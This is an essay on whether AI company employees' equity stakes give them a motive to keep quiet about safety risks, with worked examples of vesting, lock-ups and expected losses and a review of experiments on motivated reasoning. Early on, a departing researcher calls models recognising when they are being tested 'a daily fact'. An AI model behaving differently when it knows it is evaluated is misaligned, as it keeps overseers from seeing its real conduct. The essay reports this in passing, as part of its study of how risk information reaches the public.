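# Financial stakes in company valuation as a motive for AI employees' silence about risk

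## How AI company staff come to own shares, and the claim about silence

Companies that develop advanced AI pay many of their employees partly in equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to shares. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, equity pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial projections described by Quartz. The value of this equity depends on the company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole business, which depends heavily on the expectation that AI systems will keep becoming more capable. Some critics and former employees have concluded that staff who notice a danger have a personal financial reason to stay silent about it.

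Their silence would matter because companies train and test models before releasing them, so staff usually see a dangerous capability before anyone else does. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned over safety from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Coxon described models that recognise when they are being tested as "just a daily fact" of the work. The general possibility of catastrophe is already public, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own prospectus warned investors about it. Insiders know the details, such as what a certain model did in a certain test, or which check a team skipped to meet a launch date. Regulators and the public mostly learn such details from the company or its staff, if at all.

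### From hiring to sale

Suppose an engineer, Ines, joins a private AI company valued at $20 billion. It has 500 million shares, so each share is worth $40. The company grants her 20,000 restricted stock units, each a promise of one share, which vest, or become hers, over four years. These figures are invented and leave out tax and later grants.

| Months after hiring | Event | Share price | Vested and unsold | Unvested | Value of both |
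|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ines receives the grant | $40 | 0 | 20,000 | $800,000 |
| 12 | The first quarter of the grant vests | $70 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 24 | Ines sells 2,000 shares in a tender offer | $120 | 8,000 | 10,000 | $2,160,000 |
| 36 | The company lists on the stock market | $200 | 13,000 | 5,000 | $3,600,000 |
| 42 | The lock-up ends, just before Ines sells | $150 | 15,500 | 2,500 | $2,700,000 |

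Ines owns none of her grant on her first day. Under the usual start-up schedule, a quarter of it vests after one year, a threshold known as the cliff, and the rest vests in instalments, in her case 1,250 units every three months. If she had left in month eleven, she would have kept nothing. AI companies have shortened this wait as they compete for the same few people. Walker (2025) explained in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI has dropped the cliff, so new staff earn equity from the day they start. Coxon told Mills that the wait at Anthropic is six months.

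Some companies grant stock options instead, or as well. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains only the amount by which the share price exceeds that fixed price. If Ines could buy at $100, a fall in the share price from $200 to $150 would reduce the value of a share by a quarter but her gain on each option by half, from $100 to $50. If the share price fell below $100, the option would not be worth using.

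For years OpenAI gave employees its own kind of stake, the profit participation unit. Investors in its for-profit subsidiary received a claim on the subsidiary's profits without owning OpenAI itself, and Sherwood News described employees' units as working in a similar way. The Information, reporting on an early staff sale at a valuation of roughly $27 billion, described the units as rights to future OpenAI profits. At one time OpenAI capped their growth at ten times the original value, so a $2 million grant could fetch at most $20 million. Newer grants are restricted stock units. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, says that sellers of the old units typically pay capital gains tax, while the new ones may be taxed as ordinary income. The difference matters much less for the question of silence than for tax, since holders of either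 kind do better when the company's prospects improve.

Turning vested equity into money is the harder part, because a private company's shares have no public market. Every so often the company arranges a tender offer, an organised sale to investors at a set price, and it writes the rules. Ines sells 2,000 of her 10,000 vested shares this way and receives $240,000. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, set out the terms of one real case, in which the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered OpenAI's staff $210 a share:

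- Only holders whose units dated back more than two years could take part.
- Each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock.
- If staff offered more shares than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

OpenAI's earlier share sales treated former employees less favourably and penalised those who had joined competitors, until criticism led the company to loosen its rules. A later sale still required two years of service (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has also held share sales for staff. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reports that an offer in February 2026 valued the company at about $350 billion, although its latest funding round had valued it at $380 billion. Employees of a private company may therefore face more than one price for the same shares, and they can sell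 only when their employer allows it.

A stock market listing ends this dependence, though with a delay. Staff and early investors normally agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period, which The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* says is customarily 180 days. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, staggered its release instead. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four more batches of 303 to 353 million shares become available for sale between mid-December and early February, and the rest are released after each earnings report over the next year.

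Ines has an ordinary lock-up of about six months, during which the price drops from $200 to $150. Her 15,500 vested shares then sell for $2,325,000 instead of the $3,100,000 they would have fetched at the listing price. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras also fell sharply in the six months after its listing, at the expense of employees who had held on.

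By month 36, Ines has received $240,000 in cash from her grant and holds $3.6 million on paper. Each $1 change in the share price changes her wealth by $18,000. Her grant is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's $1.5 million is only an average, and its most sought-after researchers probably receive more.

Companies are open about why they grant equity. In model wording for a prospectus, the law firm Cooley describes equity awards as a way to align executives' interests with those of stockholders and to keep executives and other employees from leaving. Critics accept that description but worry about the alignment's other effects.

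### What the claim says

The claim is that a stake in the company's valuation gives staff a personal reason not to voice concerns that could slow development. It is true of an employee only if they believe something is dangerous, expect that saying so could lower the valuation, and keep quiet at least partly because of that expectation. Silence here means withholding a concern from anyone who might act on it, whether a manager, a colleague, a regulator or the public.

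The expectation about the valuation is often wrong. Shareholders want to hear about a security hole before customers find it, so for many kinds of problem Ines's shares give her a reason to speak, at least inside the company. The conflict arises when the remedy is delay. Postponing a launch costs shareholders money now, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who own no shares, or would have come after the staff had sold. A concern raised privately with a manager will also rarely change a valuation, whereas a public accusation in the weeks before a listing might. The claim is therefore most plausible for public warnings that call for a slowdown, and fairly weak for routine bug reports.

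### Four routes from shares to silence

People who make the claim often run together several different mechanisms. They lead to different expectations about who will be silent, and when.

The simplest explanation for silence is deliberate self-interest. An employee sees a danger, thinks about the money and says nothing. If this is common, staff should be franker in private than in public, and franker after selling their shares than before. There are hints of both. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes off-the-record interviews in which AI researchers admitted that mass job losses were coming, yet kept building. But people in the industry discuss job losses openly, so the interviews are weak evidence that staff are hiding anything. Mills observes that researchers other than Coxon who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work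 and presumably after their stock had vested. But people with no safety concerns also like to wait for a vesting date before they quit. Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, clearly thought a stake could taint a warning: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He did still hold equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

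Motivated reasoning acts earlier, on the belief itself. The employee weighs the evidence to reach the welcome conclusion, usually without noticing, and sincerely comes to think that the danger is small. Such a person is not keeping silent, because they have no concern to withhold, and they would appear just as calm in an anonymous survey as in public. Motivated reasoning would show up as a difference in belief between people who have seen the same evidence but hold different stakes, which experimenters can create in a laboratory. Neither legal protection for whistleblowers nor selling the shares would bring out a suppressed warning, since there was none, though the person's views might drift after a sale.

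An employee may also stay quiet to protect the value of colleagues' shares. If a thousand of Ines's colleagues each held as many shares as she does at the listing, a one-dollar fall in the share price would cost them $18 million in total, and many of them are her friends. Someone who has no shares left, or who has promised to give them all away, could still stay quiet for this reason. The motive should be strongest just before a tender offer or a listing, when the whole staff is waiting to sell, and it should discourage public warnings more than private talks with a manager.

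Selection can shift the average view at a company without changing anyone's mind or conduct, because people who think the company is reckless turn down its offers or resign, while people who like its prospects join and stay. Anthropic began this way. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough. OpenAI lost a group of worried people all at once, and most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan's sources say that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Growth on that scale would dilute a founding culture with or without shares, so the account is better evidence for selection than for money as its cause. Vesting partly counteracts selection, because it gives doubters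 a reason to stay until the next instalment, and those who stay for the money are exactly the people whom deliberate self-interest would keep quiet.

### Other causes of the same silence

Employees stay silent about problems even in companies where nobody has a fortune in shares. Morrison and Milliken (2000) named this pattern in *Organizational silence* and defined it as employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems or issues. The term describes a group rather than an individual. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the argument, traces the pattern to managers who fear bad news and assume that they know best. Their staff come to share a perception that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Of the employed MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85 percent recalled being unable to raise a concern at work. Because silence is so common, the fact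 that an AI company's staff keep quiet is almost no evidence that their shares are the reason.

Three of the rival explanations recur in the AI cases. One is that a contract may forbid criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused stood to lose vested equity. The penalty was the loss of equity, but the silence came from the contract. A company can end that kind of silence by releasing people from the agreement, though they would still lose money if its valuation fell.

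Fear of dismissal is harder to separate out. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who say it punished them for speaking out about safety. The company disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is right, colleagues may conclude that speaking out could get them fired. Morrison and Milliken describe how such beliefs form. Someone dissents and then misses a promotion, the story spreads, and soon everyone believes the company punishes dissent, whether or not it does. An employee with no equity could stay silent for this reason.

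Conformity is the reluctance to be the only person who objects, and it has no particular connection with pay. It should weaken as soon as one or two colleagues speak up, while a financial stake stays the same size however many people have spoken.

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. Asked why, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent named fear of losing equity or vesting. A marketing agency's poll is weak evidence for the exact percentages, and an "accuracy concern" can be very minor, but the results suggest that workers worry about their equity about as much as their reputation.

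The claim about silence, however, concerns a fall in the company's valuation, which is different from losing equity. An employee forfeits unvested equity by losing the job, so the fear of losing it is a fear of dismissal with more money at stake, and a warning that stays anonymous avoids that loss. A fall in valuation reduces the value of every shareholder's stake, including that of someone who gave the warning anonymously or left years ago. The two losses are connected because a higher valuation increases the amount an employee forfeits if dismissed. Ines's last 5,000 unvested units would have been worth $200,000 at the price on the day she was hired, and at the listing they are worth $1 million.

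## What one employee stands to lose by speaking

Which of these two losses should worry an employee more depends on how likely each one is. Tomas, a hypothetical researcher at an AI company worth $1 trillion, holds $10 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested shares. He thinks the next model is too dangerous to release on schedule. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the probabilities are guesses.

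Suppose that a public warning from Tomas has a 1% chance of causing a delay, and that the delay would cut the company's valuation by 20%. His vested shares would then lose $2 million. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which is the average he would lose if he could take the same gamble many times:

0.01 × 0.20 × $10 million = $20,000

This is 0.2% of his vested holding. (His unvested shares would fall too, which adds $12,000.) Now suppose the warning also brings a 10% chance that the company dismisses him, in which case he forfeits everything unvested:

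0.10 × $6 million = $600,000

The second loss is thirty times the first. To make them equal, the chance of causing a delay would have to rise to 30%, or the chance of dismissal would have to fall to one in 300. The gap is wide because Tomas loses money through the share price only if his warning changes what a trillion-dollar company does, but he can lose his job just by angering a manager. For one person, then, equity that depends on keeping the job is a much stronger motive for silence than the share price.

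The $600,000 estimate is probably too high for someone with Tomas's skills, because a rival might hire him and grant him new equity. If the new grant were worth $4 million, dismissal would cost him $2 million and the expected loss would be $200,000, still ten times the loss through the share price. But he would not get this new equity if the warning made other companies reluctant to hire him.

### The free-rider objection

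Economists have long doubted that shares give ordinary employees much reason to work harder. An employee who works harder does all the extra work but shares the reward with every other shareholder, so each has an incentive to leave the effort to others. This is called the free-rider problem, or the 1/N problem, because each of N people who share a reward equally receives only 1/N of it. Tomas owns one hundred-thousandth of his company, so he would have to raise its value by $2 billion to earn $20,000 through his shares. If his stake is too small to make him work harder, it may also seem too small to keep him quiet about risk.

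The objection is weaker for silence than for effort. On the assumptions above, a warning would reduce the company's value by an expected $2 billion, and few other things an ordinary researcher could do at work would change it that much. Silence also takes no effort, and nobody can see that Tomas is withholding anything. Still, the money he would save for himself by protecting the share price is small compared with his wealth.

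His colleagues' combined loss is much larger. Suppose that staff together hold $230 billion in shares, close to the $232 billion that Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives for Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. With the same 1% and 20%, their expected loss is:

0.01 × 0.20 × $230 billion = $460 million

Spread evenly over 5,300 people, that is about $87,000 each. If the delay happened, together they would lose $46 billion, or nearly $9 million each. Tomas might not mind losing his own $20,000 and still hesitate to do that to the people he eats lunch with. They also have good reason to talk him out of speaking.

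Free-riding could discourage this pressure too, since each colleague would rather leave the awkward conversation to someone else, but a conversation takes very little effort. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) analysed how shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring can motivate people in organisations where free-riding would otherwise suppress the effect of profit sharing. A later study, *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting*, tested the related idea that a share of the profits may be too small to make people work harder yet large enough to make them report colleagues who shirk. In the experiment, workers who shared in the firm's profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers.

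That evidence is about shirking, not safety warnings, though colleagues waiting to sell their shares may resent both for the same reason. Workers with a stake told management more, which also fits the earlier point that shares can give staff a reason to speak up inside the company.

Founders have more to lose, since one with $5 billion in shares would face an expected loss of $10 million from the same warning. They also have a say in who gets dismissed, so the share price can affect whether Tomas keeps his job even if he hardly cares about it himself.

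### Would anyone trade survival for money?

An obvious reply is that no sane person would do this if advanced AI might kill everyone, including Tomas and his family, and leave his shares worthless. People at these companies do take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

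In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. This is five times the $20,000 that Tomas would lose through the share price, so the objection looks sound.

But the $100,000 buys a certain reduction in risk, and Tomas can buy only a small chance of one. Suppose that the delay he wants would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. His warning has a 1% chance of bringing it about, so his own chance of survival rises by one in 10,000:

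0.01 × 0.01 × $10 million = $1,000

By speaking, Tomas would give up an expected $620,000 for personal safety worth $1,000. If he cares only about himself, he should keep quiet, even though he believes his company's technology has a one in ten chance of killing him.

His warning has only a small chance of causing a delay. That reduces his expected loss on his shares and his expected gain in safety by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. If he values his life at $10 million, a $2 million fall in his shares would equal the benefit of a delay that lowers his risk of death by 20 percentage points. The possible loss of his job isn't reduced in this way, because the company can dismiss him whether or not the warning achieves anything. A selfish person could therefore be willing to press a button that would cause a slowdown, but still refuse to speak up for one.

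Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without counting future generations. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest heavily but notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending, and suggests national governments as a natural choice. A government can make everyone pay for a benefit they all share, whereas Tomas would bear the whole cost himself and almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

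If he cares about those other people, the result reverses. Voting poses the same puzzle, since millions of people vote even though one vote almost never decides a large election. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) showed that a person with both selfish and social preferences can have good reason to vote, because the social preferences dominate in a large election. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) carries Gelman's explanation. The chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters. The personal benefit of a better government stays the same, so its expected value shrinks towards zero. The benefit to the whole country grows with the population, which offsets the falling chance.

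Improving the survival chances of all eight billion people alive by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Tomas's expected loss of $620,000 is about 78 cents per life, which he could think worth paying without being unusually selfless.

This reasoning depends on Tomas believing that a delay would help. Many people in the industry argue that if one company slows down, a less careful rival will overtake it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic will not slow its development on its own and regards most such measures as useful only if the whole industry adopts them. If Tomas shares that view, he may put the benefit of a delay at his company near zero, and then neither self-interest nor concern for humanity gives him a reason to demand one. The view may well be correct, but it is also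 a very comfortable one for a shareholder, so motivated reasoning could easily lead him to it.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row changes the original case only as described. The last column gives the value of the improvement in Tomas's chance of survival, excluding everyone else's.

| What changes | Expected loss through the share price | Expected loss through dismissal | Value of his own added safety |
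|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $600,000 | $1,000 |
| He warns anonymously, with a 0.5% chance of dismissal | $20,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| He is senior, and his warning has a 20% chance of causing a delay | $400,000 | $600,000 | $20,000 |
| The delay removes the whole 10% risk of extinction | $20,000 | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| He values his own life at $50 million | $20,000 | $600,000 | $5,000 |
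| He has already left, holds only $2 million in shares, and the delay removes the whole risk | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Speaking is in the employee's interest only in the last row, where Tomas has no job to lose and few shares. Employees who speak anonymously avoid most of the losses, though a regulator or journalist may give less weight to a warning from someone they cannot identify. The share price is a serious motive for senior employees, because they have enough influence to expect their warnings to have an effect.

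The table leaves out the possibility that silence will also cost shareholders money. If the model later causes a disaster, the shares could fall by far more than 20%. Nolan cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Suppose that without the delay there is a 10% chance of an accident that halves the company's value. Preventing it is worth 5% of the valuation, so the delay costs shareholders about 15% rather than 20%. If Tomas thought the chance was 40%, he would expect the delay to cost shareholders nothing on balance, and he could warn the public and protect his shares at the same time.

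### Companies that are all AI and companies that are not

The 20% fall is an assumption about a company that sells only AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, also earns money from advertising and cloud computing. When reports emerged in July 2026 that its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive several months late, Alphabet's shares closed 4.4% lower that day, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). With that fall, Tomas's expected loss through the share price would be $4,400 instead of $20,000. An Alphabet employee with the same amount of stock therefore has less reason to worry about the share price, but just as much reason to worry about any unvested equity.

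One day's trading is a rough guide, and this delay had nothing to do with safety. The model had reportedly fallen short of Google's own expectations in coding while competitors were releasing stronger models. The News International's *Gemini AI model delays put Alphabet under pressure ahead of Q2 earnings* (2026) describes investors as already uneasy about whether Alphabet's huge spending on data centres would pay off. Part of the fall presumably reflected fear that Alphabet would lose customers to rivals, and a delay that applied to every company would not raise that fear.

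If a company's whole business is AI, its valuation could fall by more than 20%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. A warning that halted that work would threaten most of what investors are paying for. But even if the valuation halved, Tomas's expected loss would be $50,000, a twelfth of what he risks through dismissal.

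Ordinary trading can also cause a 20% fall without anyone giving a warning. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a drop of 21%, which MarketWatch linked to the large number of shares due to come on to the market. An employee with $10 million of stock at the opening price would have lost about $2.1 million on paper that week. People used to such swings may give little thought to an expected loss of $20,000.

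### Diversification, loans and having enough

Expected losses don't measure how much a loss would hurt, which depends on what else the employee owns. According to *The Trouble with Stock Options* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy found that stock options often cost a company more than they are worth to the workers who receive them. This is because workers dislike risk, and many hold too much of their wealth in one company. Suppose that Tomas has no wealth apart from his $16 million in equity, and that each halving of his wealth would hurt him equally, a common way to model risk aversion. He would then pay about $21,000 to escape the gamble on the share price and about $735,000 to escape the gamble on his job. The first amount is only slightly more than his expected loss, but the second is considerably more.

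If he sells $8 million of his vested shares and buys a broad fund, his expected loss from a lower share price drops to $4,000, plus a little for any AI stocks in the fund. But he cannot sell unvested equity, so diversifying does not reduce the $600,000, which is the stronger motive for silence.

Borrowing against shares, by contrast, can increase what an employee stands to lose. *Anthropic's IPO Could Make Thousands of Employees Rich* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that banks including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were courting Anthropic's employees as clients before its listing, and loans secured on shares are a standard service for wealthy clients. Suppose Tomas borrows $4 million against his $10 million of vested stock to buy a house, and the bank lends up to half the value of the shares. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $8 million and he has reached the limit. If they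 fall any further, he must repay part of the loan or sell stock at a bad price. His expected loss is still $20,000, but he could now lose the house if there is a delay.

Already having enough money should make speaking easier, because each further million matters less than the one before. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that explains an earlier model by Jones to non-economists, gives a numerical example. In one version of the model, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's ordinary level, so no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7. Doubling an ordinary person's consumption raises the value from 6 to 6.5, which would justify accepting a risk of death of up to about 8%. For someone who already consumes ten times as much, doubling raises it only from 6.9 to 6.95, and the acceptable risk is about 0.7%. On this model, rich employees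 should be much less willing than poor ones to risk their lives for more money.

People who plan to give their money away may never have enough, since a charity can use the tenth million about as well as the first. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. If Tomas made the same pledge, he could tell himself that silence protects the people his donations would help. His expected loss of $620,000 would cost charity about $500,000, enough to save 100 lives at $5,000 each, but the warning would save 800,000 lives in expectation. To defend silence on these grounds, he would have to believe that the delay would lower the risk of extinction by less than about one in 800,000, or that his donations would themselves do a great deal to reduce that risk.

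## Experiments on belief when money is at stake

Tomas's decision depended on probabilities he had to guess, such as how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction. If his shares influence those guesses, he could do the arithmetic honestly and still reach the answer that suits him. Comparing the beliefs of AI company staff and outsiders cannot show whether this happens, because the two groups could have differed before the staff joined. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning financial stakes at random, so that people who would gain from an answer are otherwise much like those who would lose from it.

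### A stake in the price of wheat

In the simplest of these experiments, participants had a financial stake but no clients, colleagues or side to defend. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of supposed wheat prices, adapted from stock prices, and asked them to predict the price on a later day, which could be anywhere from £4,000 to £16,000. Some students were "Farmers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which that day's price exceeded £4,000. The rest were "Bakers", who had to buy the wheat and earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price was below £16,000. All students could also earn a bonus for accuracy, worth at most £1 in the standard version.

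A prediction had no effect on the price, so a Farmer gained nothing by making a high one. Farmers still predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, on average, and a gap that size would very rarely arise by chance. This is wishful thinking in Mayraz's sense, which means believing something more readily because it would make you better off. The effect was small, however. If the two roles shifted forecasts by equal amounts in opposite directions, each moved the average forecast by £226, about 2% of the possible range, and the role explained only about 2% of the variation in forecasts of the same chart.

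Deliberate misreporting would probably have narrowed the gap, because a cautious Farmer has a reason to forecast too low and collect the accuracy bonus if the wheat sells badly. Thirteen students admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess, and Mayraz left them out of the main analysis. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

The gap was £276 among the least confident students and £628 among the more confident, although the difference between those two figures could be chance. If the students thought prices were unpredictable and simply wrote down a number they liked, the least confident should have shown the largest gap.

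### Taking a side

Experiments on bargaining come closer to the situation of an AI company's employees than experiments in which people only have a financial stake in a number. Besides having a financial stake, the employees work for one side of an argument and read evidence that people can interpret in several ways.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half were plaintiffs suing for $100,000 and half were defendants. Everyone read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge who had read the same material had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. The outcome counted towards their grades in a negotiation course.

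In pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did. The judge had awarded $30,560. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute such gaps to each side giving more weight to the parts of the file that favour it. Failing to settle cost money, and it was associated with larger gaps. Across the whole experiment, predictions were $6,562 apart on average in pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in pairs that did not.

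The other pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Their gap was only $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the pairs without the exercise. In earlier work by the same researchers, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a company that wants frank risk assessments would probably get more from making each team write the case against its own launch than from a training course on motivated reasoning.

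Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Auditors' reputations depend on objectivity, so they may be harder to sway than students in a classroom. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant.

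The effect was modest, at eight percentage points, but the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and the client was imaginary.

Moore and his co-authors then brought in money. They recruited 112 people from newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, consisting of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Advisers worked under one of three pay schemes:

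- a flat fee of $9
- $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the sale price moved in their client's favour
- $3 plus whatever the client chose to award them afterwards, up to $10

After advising their clients, the advisers each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned another $3 if the valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

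The pay scheme made no significant difference to these private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a good deal for their client, leaned towards the client's side. But with only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect of pay. Pay did change what advisers told their clients. Advisers hoping for a further award endorsed the client's valuation outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and most of the changes they suggested were more extreme than the client's own proposal. In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the private valuations still differed by $5.2 million.

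These results are awkward for anyone who blames shares in particular. If simply working for someone tilts a person's judgement, an AI company could pay flat salaries and still employ people who underestimate the dangers of its products. The gaps in predictions and valuations were also larger, relative to the possible range, when people had a side to argue:

| Experiment | What participants gained from a favourable outcome | Gap between the two sides | Gap as a share of the range |
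|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz, wheat prices | Up to £12 | £452 | 4% |
| Babcock and colleagues, lawsuit | Course grades | $21,783 | 22% |
| Moore and colleagues, three pay schemes | Nothing, a share of the gain or a possible award | $7.8 million | 26% |
| Moore and colleagues, flat fee only | Nothing | $5.2 million | 17% |

The range is £12,000 for wheat, $100,000 for the lawsuit (the amount claimed), and $30 million for the company sale (the figure Moore's team used to calculate pay). The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in more than the stake. A price chart offers very little support for wishful thinking, whereas a case file contains arguments for both sides. Evidence about the dangers of AI is much more like the case file.

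### Biased belief or deliberate misstatement

The private valuations are some evidence that advisers were not just lying to please their employers, because only the experimenter would read these valuations and honesty paid better. Advisers could also bet on their own private valuations, winning $6 instead of $3 if they came within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. In the flat-fee experiment, 57% took the bet, although only 25% of all the valuations were that accurate. Advisers knew that their role had affected them somewhat but badly underestimated how much. In the experiment with three pay schemes, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, when those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

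Still, $3 is a small reward for honesty, and people may have wanted to be consistent with the advice they had just given. A better way to separate belief from lying is to vary when people learn what they stand to gain.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned of the commission before assessing the investments, and others learned of it afterward. Both groups knew about the commission when they gave their advice, so both had the same reason to lie. But the advisers who knew from the start recommended the commissioned investment more often. Since the groups differed only in what they knew while assessing the investments, the commission must have affected the assessment itself.

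Varying when advisers learn of a commission can separate lying from motivated reasoning. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of advisers recommend the worse investment when there is no commission, 45% when they learn of one late, and 60% when they learn of one early. Lying can explain the rise from 30% to 45%, but not the further rise to 60%, because the early group has no more to gain from lying than the late group. That 15-point difference is a minimum estimate of the effect of motivated reasoning, since some of the late group may also have persuaded themselves at the last moment that the worse investment was better.

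The bargaining researchers had used the same idea in 1995, together with the economist Colin Camerer. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2006), describes their design. One group learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before reading the case, and the other only after reading it and predicting the award. Both groups then negotiated with the same incentive to bluff. The first group reached fewer settlements. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

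Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that a self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of early roles on settlement. A safer conclusion is that early knowledge of a role probably biases how people read a case but may have only a slight effect on what they then do.

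Employees who receive equity are nearly always in the position of the advisers who learn of the commission first. Ines received her grant on the day she started, before she had seen any safety test results. Many of Anthropic's early staff, by contrast, had thought about AI risk for years before any company offered them shares. If the experiments are a guide, equity should affect the opinions such people already held less than opinions formed on the job, because they would have to change an existing estimate. But every new model brings new evidence, and they interpret it as shareholders, like everyone else. The effect of order is also a reason to have people without equity assess a risk first, before those who hold shares discuss it.

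### Accuracy payments and clearer evidence

There is no sign that paying people more for accuracy reduced the bias in Mayraz's experiment. Mayraz varied the maximum accuracy bonus between sessions, and the gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with a bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase may be due to chance.

This result helps to decide between two theories of why people think wishfully. In a model called Optimal Expectations, by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and trade that pleasure against the cost of being wrong. Mayraz shows that a forecast should then shift by:

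weight on pleasant anticipation × stake × variance ÷ accuracy pay

The stake is how much the person's payoff changes when the price changes by £1, and the variance measures how uncertain the person is about the price. With five times the accuracy pay, the bias should fall to a fifth, and Mayraz's data reject that prediction. In Mayraz's own model the bias is a flaw in how people form beliefs, and the cost of error plays no part:

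optimism × stake × variance

Both formulas predict less bias when the evidence is clearer, and the experiment supports this. The gap was £635 for the six charts the students felt least sure about and £269 for the other six.
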